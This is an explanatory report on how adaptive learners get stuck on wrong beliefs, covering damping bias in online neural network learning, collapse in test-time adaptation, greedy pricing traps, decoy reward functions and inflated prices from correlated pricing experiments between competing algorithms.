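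Lippi calls the familiar conflict between stabilising a machine and learning about it the "Identifiability Trap". The experiment tests this only in part, because the large reference movement kept supplying variation while the network adapted. The experiment did not include a long quiet period followed by a new demand, which is when bursts tend to occur.

Lippi also derives an upper limit of 2/L on the learning rate, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. For the two-weight network with x = 1, the limit is about 1 at the pair (1, 1) and 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Calculating L during operation is impractical for real networks, so the gradient cap is a rough substitute. It limits the size of each step but does not guarantee that the network learns the right function.

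### What excitation and damping can add

*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that compresses a stream of sensor data, reconstructs the signal and uses the reconstruction error to correct every layer. It shows that the update rule keeps this error from growing as long as changes in the outside world stay within limits. But errors in different layers can cancel each other, so the corrections can stop while the weights are still wrong.

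Shen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is persistent excitation of the network's gradients, rather than of the regressor. The second is damping, which corresponds to leakage towards zero in adaptive control and to weight decay in ordinary training.

Damping keeps the weights bounded, but it cannot find their true values. For one weight θ with true value θ*, the damped rule is

dθ/dt = −κθ + λφ²(θ* − θ),

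where κ is the damping, λ the learning rate and φ the signal. The weight settles at θ*·λφ²/(λφ² + κ). If κ is a tenth of λφ², this is 91% of the true value, and if the signal disappears, the weight decays to zero. The proof by Shen and colleagues that damping brings all weights to their ideal values replaces the pull towards zero with a pull towards those ideal values, which the learner does not know. The correct equation has an extra term, κθ*, that produces the bias. Patil describes the same bias in leakage.

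The proof also needs restrictive assumptions to ensure that only one set of ideal weights exists. Every activation function must be strictly monotonic, which excludes the widely used ReLU because it is flat for negative inputs. The output's sensitivities to each layer's weights must never be zero or change sign. Each layer must also be smoothly invertible, so it needs as many outputs as inputs, but the proposed network compresses its input.

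Even these assumptions make each layer's weight unique only when the other layer is fixed. For example, the network w₁·w₀·x meets them if its weights and input are all positive, but infinitely many pairs of weights give the same output. Shen and colleagues present no experiments yet, but they plan to test whether natural sensor streams provide enough excitation.

Nar and Sastry had already applied persistence of excitation to the training of neural networks in 2019. They point out that the signals exciting a layer's weights come from the layer before it, so a varied input does not guarantee varied signals deeper in the network. They prove that, in deep linear networks with one output, training with weight decay almost surely ends with weight matrices of rank one. The signals in the hidden layers then vary in only one direction, no matter how many examples the training set contains. The kind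 of damping that Shen and colleagues recommend could therefore reduce the excitation that the inner layers need.

Nar and Sastry's remedy is to perturb the signals entering every layer during training. Suppose a hidden neuron computes the product of two inputs that are zero in all the training data. Varying each input by 0.1 changes the neuron's output by at most 0.01, which may be too little to show how later layers use it. Perturbing the neuron's output directly has a much larger effect. This can make the network less sensitive to unfamiliar signals, but the target values stay the same, so it provides no new measurements of the machine, which would require changing the machine's actual inputs.

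### Replaying informative data

In 2010, Chowdhary and Johnson proposed concurrent learning, which stores informative data the machine produced earlier, for example during start-up, and uses them in every update along with the current observation. The stored observations need to cover all directions only once, so the machine does not have to keep producing variation. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (2013) notes that engineers can check this condition from the recorded data while the machine is running. They cannot check persistence of excitation this way, because it also concerns future data.

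In the first section's example, two signals were always equal and their true effects were (1, 0), but the learner stopped at (0.5, 0.5). Replay corrects this if the learner has stored one observation in which the first signal was 1, the second was 0 and the outcome was 1. Only the estimates (1, 0) fit both that observation and the current data, so the learner converges to the true effects even though the current signals are always equal.

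Replay can mislead if the machine has changed since the recording. Suppose the first signal's effect rises to 2 but the stored observation remains. The old observation fits only if the first estimate is 1, and the current data fit only if the two estimates add up to 2. The learner settles on (1, 1), which fits both without error but attributes the change to the second signal, which has no effect. Discarding the old data avoids this mistake, but the current data again determine only the sum. A fresh probe would separate the two effects. Replay also doesn't remove confounding from the stored data.

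Hart and colleagues extend concurrent learning to all layers of a deep network. This is harder because the gradients in the stored record depend on the weights used to calculate them, so early errors could fill the record with poor information. Their method stores data only after its estimate of the machine's rate of change has settled, and later rebuilds the record with newer weights. If the data are informative enough over a finite period, the weights converge to a neighbourhood of ideal values. These values are a local optimum within a chosen range and depend partly on a regularisation term.

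In simulations, this method approximated the machine's dynamics 40.5% to 73.6% better than a baseline without replay. On states away from the training trajectory, the improvements were 58.9% and 74.8%. Tracking error and control effort stayed about the same, so you could not tell from tracking performance alone which controller had the better model.

### Classifiers that adapt without labels

Neural networks that adapt without controlling anything can also start well and fail later. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier updates itself on new, unlabelled images to cope with changes such as fog or sensor noise. A common method, Tent, minimises the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which makes them more confident. A classifier that confidently assigns every image to the same class also has minimal entropy, so it scores as well on this objective as one that is confident and correct.

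*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than an earlier benchmark. Each image had two kinds of corruption, and over the stream one gradually faded as the other grew. The difficulty stayed constant within each stream, so harder images alone would not explain a fall in accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in percent for a standard network, ResNet-50.

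| Method | Earlier benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

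ETA more than doubled the classifier's accuracy on the earlier benchmark and showed no sign of failure, but on the longer medium stream it ended up far worse than no adaptation. Test length may also explain why *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in 256 batches of small images. The streams used by Press and colleagues contain about 117,000 batches at 64 images per batch.

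*CAMA* (2026) proves that corruption can compress image features and bias predictions towards some classes, and that entropy minimisation amplifies this bias until the classifier collapses. In medical imaging, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that collapse was more likely when predictions were strongly biased before adaptation. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran one method with different random seeds and obtained several low-entropy solutions, some of which generalised better than others.

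The current remedies differ in how much adaptation they give up:

- *CAMA* adds a term that discourages assigning all images to one class, with a theoretical guarantee against collapse. Too much weight on this term hinders adaptation.
- *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* maintains several candidate models, so it does not depend on a single path of updates.
- *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a fixed copy of the model as a teacher. This often prevents collapse in long runs, where a slowly updated teacher fails, but it can slow adaptation.
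- Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output.

Lim and colleagues compared several remedies on the hard streams. ROID, a 2024 method that blends the adapted weights with the original ones, reached 12.5% accuracy. Fixed resets raised accuracy to 15.4%, and resets triggered by concentrated predictions raised it to 22.2%. Adding ReservoirTTA, from 2025, gave 13.7%, while adding COME, also from 2025, reduced accuracy to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

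This collapse resembles bursting in that performance is good at first and then fails, sometimes abruptly, but the mechanism is different. The classifier's predictions do not affect which images arrive next, so there is no closed loop through the outside world. Entropy minimisation also pushes a biased classifier towards collapse, whereas in bursting the weights merely drift in directions the data do not constrain. Press and colleagues found that the weights exploded only after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights would not have given an early warning.

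Recovery also differs. In Åström's and Anderson's loops, a burst produces large prediction errors that help to correct the estimates. A collapsed classifier makes confident predictions and receives no labels that would reveal its errors, so it usually needs a reset or another outside correction. More varied images would not provide that correction, but a small random sample of labels could detect the failure. With 100 labelled images for every 1,000 update steps, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 40% to 1%.

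## A pricing algorithm that stops experimenting too early

Unlike a collapsed classifier, which receives no labels that could expose its errors, a seller gets a sales figure after every price it sets. Those figures can still fit a false model of demand perfectly.

Suppose a seller sells 10 − p units at price p, so its revenue is p(10 − p). The best price is 5, which earns 25. The seller knows that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but not where the line starts or how steep it is. After each period, it fits a line to its past sales and charges the price that would earn the most if that line were correct. This greedy rule applies certainty equivalence to pricing.

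Suppose the seller charges 3 and sells 7 units. The model "demand = 14 − (7/3)p" also gives 7 units at that price, and under this model the best price is 14/(2 × 7/3) = 3. The seller therefore charges 3 again, sells 7 again on average and earns 21 per period. No later sale contradicts the model, because the two lines differ only at prices the seller never charges.

Many companies set prices in a similar way. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) cite a 2003 consultancy report that found pricing executives rarely experiment. Keskin and Zeevi add that banks often leave the interest rate on a consumer loan unchanged for long periods, so they know how customers respond to that rate but not to others.

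### A false model for every price

For any price q between 0 and 10, not just 3, the line with intercept 2(10 − q) and slope −(10 − q)/q predicts the true sales at q and makes q look optimal. The loss per period is (q − 5)².

| Price charged | Units sold | Model that confirms the price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 14 − (7/3)p | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 − 1.5p | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 − p (the true model) | 25 |
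| 6 | 4 | 8 − (2/3)p | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 − 0.25p | 16 |

All the false models are wrong about customers' sensitivity to price. At a price of 3, a 1% increase would reduce sales by about 0.43%, but the model in the first row predicts a 1% reduction, which would cancel the gain from the higher price.

A seller with a fixed sales target would not have this problem. If it wanted to sell exactly 7 units, and its model correctly predicted sales of 7 units at the current price, that price would be right even if the model had the wrong slope. The regulator that only had to minimise variance avoided the problem for the same reason. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) point out in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* that a seller maximising revenue doesn't know in advance how many units it should sell. Infinitely many models are self-confirming, and all but the true one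 lead to a price that is too high or too low.

### Where the seller gets stuck

If sales had no noise, any two different prices would be enough to determine the whole line, and the greedy seller would charge 5 from the third period on. Noise in the first few sales can lead the seller to estimate the wrong line. Suppose it starts with prices of 2 and 4, at which it would sell 8 and 6 units on average, but happens to sell 9.33 and 4.67. The line through these two points is 14 − (7/3)p, so it charges 3 in the third period.

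Later noise does little to correct the mistake. Each unusually good or bad period shifts the fitted line and moves the price, but these movements shrink roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of periods. The spread of past prices, measured by the sum of their squared deviations from the average, determines how precisely the seller can estimate the slope. The two starting prices contribute 2 to this sum. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a linear approximation suggests that the next million periods add only about 1, whereas alternating between prices of 2 and 4 would add a million.

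The early estimate of the slope therefore has a lasting effect. An estimated slope of −b leads to a price near 10/(1 + b), so a seller charges too little if it overestimates its customers' sensitivity to price and too much if it underestimates it. Starting prices that are further apart make a large mistake less likely. With prices of 2 and 4, the standard error of the slope is 0.71, and an estimate of −7/3 is 1.9 standard errors from the truth. With prices of 2 and 8, the same estimate would be 5.7 standard errors away.

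### How researchers found the trap

The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller choosing from a finite list of prices may never identify the best one, even if it weighs future profit correctly. He called this incomplete learning. Two years later, Anderson and Taylor simulated the greedy least-squares rule on a different task, steering an output to a known target, and concluded that the rule worked. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 by showing that, for some parameter values, the decisions have a positive probability of settling permanently at the edge of the permitted range.

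Den Boer and Zwart extended the proof to pricing with linear demand and normally distributed noise. They showed that the greedy seller has a nonzero chance of charging the highest permitted price in every period from the third onwards. They concede that this chance may be very small and that a manager who saw it happen would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle well inside the permitted range, and that the final price is almost never the best one.

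Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, calculated how likely the trap is in a much simpler case. The seller knows that demand follows one of two curves. At price p, the chance that a customer buys is either 1.4 − 0.9p, which makes the best price 0.78, or 0.8 − 0.3p, which makes it 1.33. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the customer's decision doesn't help the seller tell them apart. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

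The seller updates the probability it assigns to the second curve by Bayes' rule and charges the price with the highest expected profit. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the price rises from 0.78 to 1.33, and the price is 1 when the probability is 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with linear curves, the probability can approach 2/3 but never cross it. A seller that starts at 1/2 must therefore end at either 0 or 2/3. Bayesian beliefs do not change on average, so the average final probability must also be 1/2, which means the chance of ending at 2/3 is (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 75%. The seller is certain to get stuck at 2/3 if the second curve is true and has a 50% chance of getting stuck there if the first is true.

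In the simulations, the average loss after 500 customers equaled the best possible profit from about 27 customers, and it was still growing at a constant rate. With a second pair of curves, which were S-shaped, the greedy price instead jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changed. It skipped the uninformative price of 0.95, and the seller learned the truth quickly without any experiments.

The proofs by Lai and Robbins and by den Boer and Zwart both depended on the limits of the permitted range, which left open whether those limits caused the problem. The trap that Keskin and Zeevi found in certainty-equivalence control does not depend on such limits. They also found that random fluctuations in the unknown sensitivity do not rule out the trap, even if the total variation is large, but a steady drift away from the uninformative value does if it is fast enough. A learner can also avoid the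 trap without deliberate experiments by limiting how much past data it uses. This probably works because estimates from less data are noisier, which keeps the decisions changing.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

These results covered particular demand curves, but *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a general condition for when greedy learning fails. The learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, such as prices, and receives a noisy reward. It has a finite list of possible reward functions, including the true one, and each function gives the average reward of every option. After some initial data, the learner always picks the function with the smallest squared error on past rewards and chooses the option with the highest average reward under that function.

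A decoy is a false reward function with two properties:

- The option it rates best is not truly the best one.
- It gives the correct average reward for that option.

In the pricing example, the demand curve 14 − (7/3)p generates a decoy. It predicts that the best price is 3, with revenue of 21. Charging 3 does earn 21, as predicted, but charging 5 would earn 25.

A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the exact average reward of any inferior option is enough to tell that the option is inferior. This is equivalent to having no decoy. A seller that knew the slope was −1 would have a self-identifiable problem, because if it sold 7 units at a price of 3, it could work out that the intercept is 10 and that a price of 5 is better. Self-identifiability is a weaker requirement than identifiability, since the learner doesn't have to be able to work out the whole reward function.

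Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a problem is self-identifiable, the regret of greedy learning grows more slowly than time, whatever the initial data. If it is not, expected regret grows in proportion to time for some amount of initial data.

The proof of success considers an inferior option that the learner has chosen many times. Its average reward is known so well that any function with the wrong value for it fits the data worse than the true function does, so the learner must pick a function with the right value. Because the problem is self-identifiable, that function assigns a higher value to some other option, and the learner stops choosing the inferior one. The resulting regret is at most of order (K/Γ)² log t, where the gap Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the values that the true function and any other function on the list assign to the same option.

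The proof that the learner can fail assumes that it starts by sampling each option once. It then fails if two unlucky events occur together. First, the samples of every option except the one the decoy ranks highest fall close to the decoy's predictions. Second, the average reward of that top-ranked option stays close to its true value forever. The decoy then always fits the data best, so the learner never tries the other options again. The two events are independent because they concern different options, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur.

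### How likely and how costly the trap is

The guaranteed minimum chance of being trapped can be tiny. It is of order e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is a constant and Γ is now the gap between the decoy and the other functions. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, each of the nine other samples has at most a 4% chance of falling close enough to the decoy's prediction. The chance that all nine do so is below 3 in 10 trillion, and the chance that the second event also happens is smaller still.

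This bound counts only one way of getting stuck, so the true probability may be much higher. In the example from Harrison and colleagues, it was 75%. Slivkins and colleagues also give a standard example with options whose rewards are unrelated. Suppose one option pays off 60% of the time and another 50%, and the learner tries each once. There is a 20% chance that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. The better option then has an average of zero, and the learner never returns to it.

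Decoys exist for almost every instance of several common problem classes:

- **Linear rewards in two or more dimensions.** A decoy can reverse the sign of the smallest parameter and make the parameters smaller overall, so that it predicts the correct reward for the option it wrongly rates best.
- **Quadratic rewards.** A decoy can have the same curvature as the true function but a slightly lower peak, a short distance to one side.
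- **Polynomial rewards.** Shifting the true curve sideways and lowering it slightly produces a decoy in the same way.
- **Rewards limited only in how fast they change between similar options.** Any inferior option with a positive reward can be the peak of a decoy that falls away on all sides.

The quadratic case also shows that a decoy may do little harm. If the curve is −(a − μ)² plus a constant and the decoy's peak is 0.1 away from μ, the learner loses only 0.01 per round. The total loss still grows in proportion to time, so this is a failure under the theorem, as is a seller stuck at 4.9 instead of 5. The theorem therefore shows how widespread the trap is, but not how much learners lose to it in practice.

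The exact dividing line holds for finite lists of reward functions. For infinite lists, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result that requires a margin on both sides of the line and leaves some borderline cases undecided. With an infinite list, the learner may keep switching between infinitely many functions without ever changing its choice, so changing estimates do not prove that it is still experimenting.

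Self-identifiability also makes the problem easy for almost any method. Slivkins and colleagues prove that an algorithm succeeds as long as it avoids options that the data have already shown to be inferior, so when a greedy rule works well, it is mostly because of the problem rather than the rule.

### When circumstances vary by themselves

A learner may face varied situations, or contexts, such as customers with different characteristics. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same unknown weights for every customer. Slivkins and colleagues prove that there are no decoys if each option's features vary in every direction, independently of the other options' features. Under any fixed rule, the learner then chooses options whose features cover all directions, so their rewards determine all the weights. Even very small variations are enough in principle, although smaller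 variations make learning slower.

If the features vary in too few directions, the learner can again get stuck on a false belief. Suppose one weight affects only a single option, whose features never change. A learner that believes this weight is −1 when it is really 1 avoids the option, so it gets no evidence about it. Varied contexts also don't help when we can assume only that similar cases have similar rewards, because results for one customer then provide little evidence about very different customers. The later case on recommender systems discusses how variety among users can provide exploration without deliberate experiments.

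Changing stock can have a similar effect. According to *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), den Boer and Zwart showed in 2015 that a slightly modified greedy policy learns when a seller has limited stock and repeated selling seasons, because the best price changes with the remaining stock. *Learning to bid and bundle* studies a retailer that also bids for advertisements. Greedy bidding works well as long as bids switch on and off with stock and time, but learning stops once the plan is to bid nothing, because a bid of zero attracts no clicks. A single positive bid that draws a response is enough to restart learning. Learning about prices is harder to restart, because the seller has to move away from the price that currently looks best.

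### Keeping prices apart

A short experiment would be well worth its cost for the seller stuck at a price of 3. If the seller alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 for 100 periods, average revenue per period falls from 21 to 20.75, a total cost of 25. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope falls to about 0.2. An estimate within one standard error of the true slope leads to a price between about 4.4 and 5.9, which earns at least 24 per period. The seller recovers the cost in about eight periods.

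A seller does not normally know that it is stuck, so researchers have designed rules that always maintain a minimum spread of prices. Den Boer and Zwart call theirs controlled variance pricing. The seller charges the greedy price unless it falls inside a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices. If it does, the seller chooses the best-looking price outside the interval. The interval gradually shrinks, so prices can converge to the best one.

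In the 2014 version by Keskin and Zeevi, the price in period t must be at least κ·t^(−1/4) away from the average of earlier prices, where κ is a constant. If κ is 1, the minimum distance is 0.32 in period 100 and 0.03 in period one million. Over a million periods, the squares of these distances add up to about 2,000, compared with about 1 for the greedy seller stuck near 3.

Keskin and Zeevi show that regret under any such rule grows at most as √T·log T over T periods if the rule meets two conditions. The sum of squared price deviations must grow at least as fast as √t, and the sum of squared departures from the greedy price must grow no faster than √t. A seller can also meet both conditions by charging two fixed test prices on a schedule, each about √t times in the first t periods. With several products, prices must also vary in every direction, as persistence of excitation requires.

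The simulations suggest that both too little and too much spread increase regret. Regret grew as √T when the required sum grew as √t. It grew as T^0.70 when the sum grew as t^(3/4), as T^0.64 when the sum grew as t^(1/4), and as T^0.80 when the sum grew logarithmically.

What the seller already knows can make the guarantee much stronger:

| What the seller knows | Rule | Regret grows at most as |
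|---|---|---|
| Demand is linear | Stay at least κ·t^(−1/4) from the average past price | √T·log T |
| The general form of demand, with two unknown parameters | Controlled variance pricing | T^(1/2+δ), for any δ above zero |
| Demand is linear, and average sales at one price | Stay at least κ·t^(−1/2) from that price | log T |
| One of two curves is true | Stay a fixed distance from the price where they cross | A constant |

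The third row describes a company that has charged one price for years. A seller stuck at a price of 3 knows that it sells 7 units there, so only the slope is unknown, and charging any other price provides information about it. If the best price differs from the old one, the seller keeps learning even after finding the best price. Greedy pricing can still fail in this situation, and in Keskin and Zeevi's simulation its regret grew in proportion to time.

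For the case in the last row, Harrison and colleagues found that keeping the price at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price limited the total loss to the profit from about 7 customers. Their other remedy uses a test price only when the seller's belief is close to the value at which learning stops. With a well-chosen test price of 0.5, the loss after 2,000 customers equaled the profit from about 4 customers. With a test price of 1, where the two curves cross, the loss was as high as the profit from 144 customers.

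These guarantees assume that the seller's model has the right form. In Åström's loop, a probe could not correct a model that lacked a constant, and a straight line fitted to curved demand could mislead the seller in a similar way. But Keskin and Zeevi cite work by Besbes and Zeevi indicating that wrongly assuming linear demand does less damage in some circumstances than one might expect.

### Why no rule can do much better

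Broder and Rusmevichientong proved in 2012 that uninformative prices limit how well any pricing rule can perform. In the example, every demand line that passes through 5 units at a price of 5 predicts the same sales at that price, but 5 is the best price for only one of them. If the slope is −1.1, the best price is about 4.77. To tell these lines apart, the seller has to charge something other than 5. If the true slope is −1, each such price p loses (p − 5)² and provides information about the slope in proportion to that loss. The seller therefore can't learn the slope without adding regret, as was true for the regulator with two unknown parameters, and in the worst case regret must grow at least as fast as √T.

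Later work found the same limit in more realistic markets. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (Javanmard, Nazerzadeh and Shao, 2020) covers a platform whose many products differ in how strongly buyers respond to price. Earlier methods had achieved logarithmic regret by assuming this response was known and the same for every product. When the platform has to learn it, no policy can guarantee regret below order √T. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (Bhuyan, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a seller that pools data from similar groups of customers. Pooling reduces regret considerably, but it still grows as √T.

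### Who pays for the experiments

Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons to prefer greedy rules. An experiment can be wasteful or risky for the current user, and it may be unfair because most of the benefit goes to later users. Experiments also make a system more complicated to build. Where users make their own choices, the company cannot force anyone to try an unfamiliar product. It can design incentives, but at extra cost.

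The rules above do burden early customers. The cost of a departure from the best price is proportional to its square, so a test at the minimum distance of κ·t^(−1/4) costs 100 times as much in period 100 as in period one million. But much of that cost falls on the seller, and a customer offered a low test price benefits.

Later customers do not always gain from what a seller learns, either. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In the example, consumer surplus at price p is (10 − p)²/2. If experimenting leads a seller to lower its price from 8 to 5, the surplus rises from 2 to 12.5. If it leads a seller to raise its price from 3 to 5, the surplus falls from 24.5 to 12.5, and customers would have been better off if the seller had never experimented. The fairness objection applies more easily to medical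 treatments or product recommendations, where the learner's aim is closer to the user's own interest.

Stopping early can be the right decision even for the learner. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied decision-makers who give up some reward now for information that may increase later rewards. The best strategy eventually reveals the truth in some cases and leaves learning incomplete in others. The seller stuck at 3 would lose money on its 100-period experiment if it planned to withdraw the product five periods later. A greedy seller doesn't consider how many periods remain, so it stops experimenting whether it has five left or a million.

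## Competing pricing algorithms whose experiments coincide

A seller that keeps experimenting avoids the trap of the seller stuck at a price of 3, but it can still learn the wrong demand curve if a rival's experiments happen to coincide with its own. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

10 − 2p + q

units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Neither sees the other's price. Each seller varies its price slightly around a usual level, fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, and then moves its usual price to the level that would earn the most if that line were correct.

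If the experiments are independent, the effect of the rival's price averages out and the fitted slope converges to the true value of −2. Now suppose that when one seller charges a unit more than usual, the other charges ρ more than usual on average. The first seller loses 2 units of sales from its own increase and regains ρ from its rival's, so the fitted slope converges to −2 + ρ.

For example, suppose each seller tosses a coin every day and charges 0.1 above its usual price on heads and 0.1 below on tails. If the two coins agree 95% of the time, ρ is 0.9. A seller's price is 0.2 higher on its heads days than on its tails days, and its rival's price is 0.18 higher on average. The seller's sales are 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 lower, which gives a slope of −1.1.

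### From a wrong slope to a high price

When both sellers' usual price is P, each sells 10 − P units on average, and its fitted line is

sales = (10 − P) − (2 − ρ)(p − P).

Revenue on this line peaks where sales equal (2 − ρ)p. The sellers therefore stay at P only if 10 − P = (2 − ρ)P, which gives

P = 10/(3 − ρ).

| ρ | Fitted slope | Price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 2.50 | 18.8 |
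| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.25 | −1.75 | 3.64 | 23.1 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | 4.76 | 24.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The price of 3.33 is the competitive (Nash) equilibrium, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. A single owner of both businesses would charge 5. Experiments that always move in opposite directions push the price below the competitive level, so coinciding experiments can also hurt the sellers.

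A seller could not detect the error from its own records. If ρ is 1, the line 10 − p fits every sale apart from random noise. The seller's price varies enough, but its probe is correlated with the rival's, so it is not a valid instrument. A seller at 4.76 that knew the true demand curve would cut its price to 3.69 and earn 27.2 if its rival's price did not change.

### How separate algorithms fall into step

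The sellers do not have to coordinate for this to happen. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm and ignored the other's price. In its basic form, the algorithm gives every price the score

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term grows for neglected prices, so the algorithm never abandons any of them for good, and a seller without competitors is certain to find its best price.

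Hansen and colleagues proved that when two competing algorithms each choose between two prices and demand has no noise, the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks to zero. Each algorithm tries both prices once in the first two periods. If they choose the same price each time, both record one profit from jointly high prices and one from jointly low prices. If they choose opposite prices, each records the profit from undercutting its rival and the profit from being undercut. Either way, their records are identical after two periods. Because both follow the same deterministic rule, they choose the same price in every later period. Each algorithm then compares only the profit when both prices are high with the profit when both are low, and finds that high prices earn more.

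Noise breaks this lockstep by giving the two algorithms different records. The simulations used a refined version of UCB with 91 possible prices and ran for 2 million periods. The competitive price was 0.40 and the joint monopoly price was 0.80. The table gives results for the last 1,000 periods across 500 runs. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 divided by the largest possible random shock to profit.

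| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs with prices within one cent | Profit as a share of the best possible against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

With the least noise, the median price was 88% above the competitive level. The last column shows that each seller could have earned considerably more by changing its price, given what its rival was charging. In simulations in an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues also let the noise grow or shrink over time, and concluded that the early experiments, when sellers have little data, matter most.

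Continued randomness prevented the problem. When both sellers charged a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) proves a more general version for two sellers choosing between a high and a low price. Sellers that use the same deterministic algorithm always end up charging high prices, while sellers that both keep choosing at random some of the time never do in the long run. If the randomness fades, the outcome depends on chance early on. A little randomness, such as in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent high prices.

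Evidence from real markets is only suggestive. Hansen and colleagues examined 830 products on Amazon, using prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. For many products, the top two sellers' prices had a correlation near 0 or near 1. These two sellers tended to charge more relative to other sellers where demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, seemed steadiest. But the data do not include the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a shared supplier could also make prices move together.

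Coincident experiments may also explain some results that looked like deliberate collusion. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported that learning algorithms which observed past prices kept prices high and appeared to punish rivals for cutting them. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, replicated the simulation and found high prices even when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Lambin argues that each algorithm first values its options while the others are also experimenting, and that these mistaken values persist as experimentation fades. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that prices can exceed the competitive level without collusion, which requires several firms' behaviour to jointly sustain them.

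### Independent experiments that end too soon

Even independent experiments can lead to correlated prices if the sellers stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that experiment independently for a while and then follow a greedy policy based on all their past data.

In the two-seller example, suppose each seller has charged random prices around 2 for 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without demand noise or chance correlation, each estimates the correct slope of −2 and raises its price to 3. This joint jump is ten times the size of a typical experiment. It raises the correlation ρ to about 0.5, which leads each seller to charge 3.66 next. The following prices are 4.30 and 4.63, by which time ρ is about 0.9. If the experiments had a standard deviation of 1, the first jump would have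 raised ρ only to about 0.01.

Baek and colleagues prove that if all sellers start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, their prices end up above it. When every seller's starting prices have the same average and vary very little, the long-run price depends on that average. An average below the competitive price or above the monopoly price leads to the monopoly price, while an average between the two leaves prices where they began. In one set of simulations where sellers started just below the competitive price, about three quarters of the runs ended close to the monopoly price. Larger experiments pulled prices back towards the competitive level. The effect also appeared in simulations calibrated to Boston's rental market.

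### What changes when sellers observe each other's prices

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) analyses sellers that never stop experimenting. In each batch of periods, a seller varies its price around a usual level and regresses its sales on its own price and any rivals' prices it can observe. It then moves its usual price part or all of the way to the level that looks best. Over time, the batches get longer and the price variations get smaller.

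Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to what economists call a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller charges the price that would be best if its rivals responded to any change in it by a certain amount. In the example with ρ = 0.9, each seller acts as if its rival would match 90% of any price change. This assumption is built into the seller's biased slope, so the seller does not need to believe it or know that it has a rival. The average squared distance from the long-run price shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T periods, whether that price is competitive or inflated.

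If every seller observes and accounts for all rivals' prices, the bias disappears and prices converge to the competitive equilibrium, even when experiments are correlated. Independent experiments have the same effect without price monitoring. Sellers that observe only some rivals can overcorrect. Light and Wang give an example with three small sellers that observe one large seller but not each other. All their experiments are positively correlated, but after accounting for the large seller's price, the remaining variations in the small sellers' prices are negatively correlated. Under standard assumptions about demand, this pushes prices below the competitive level.

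Convergence also requires that sellers do not overreact to each other. For linear demand and correlations that are zero or positive, Light and Wang's stability condition for each seller i is

Σ (1 + 3Aᵢⱼ)·bᵢⱼ < 2bᵢᵢ, summed over all rivals j,

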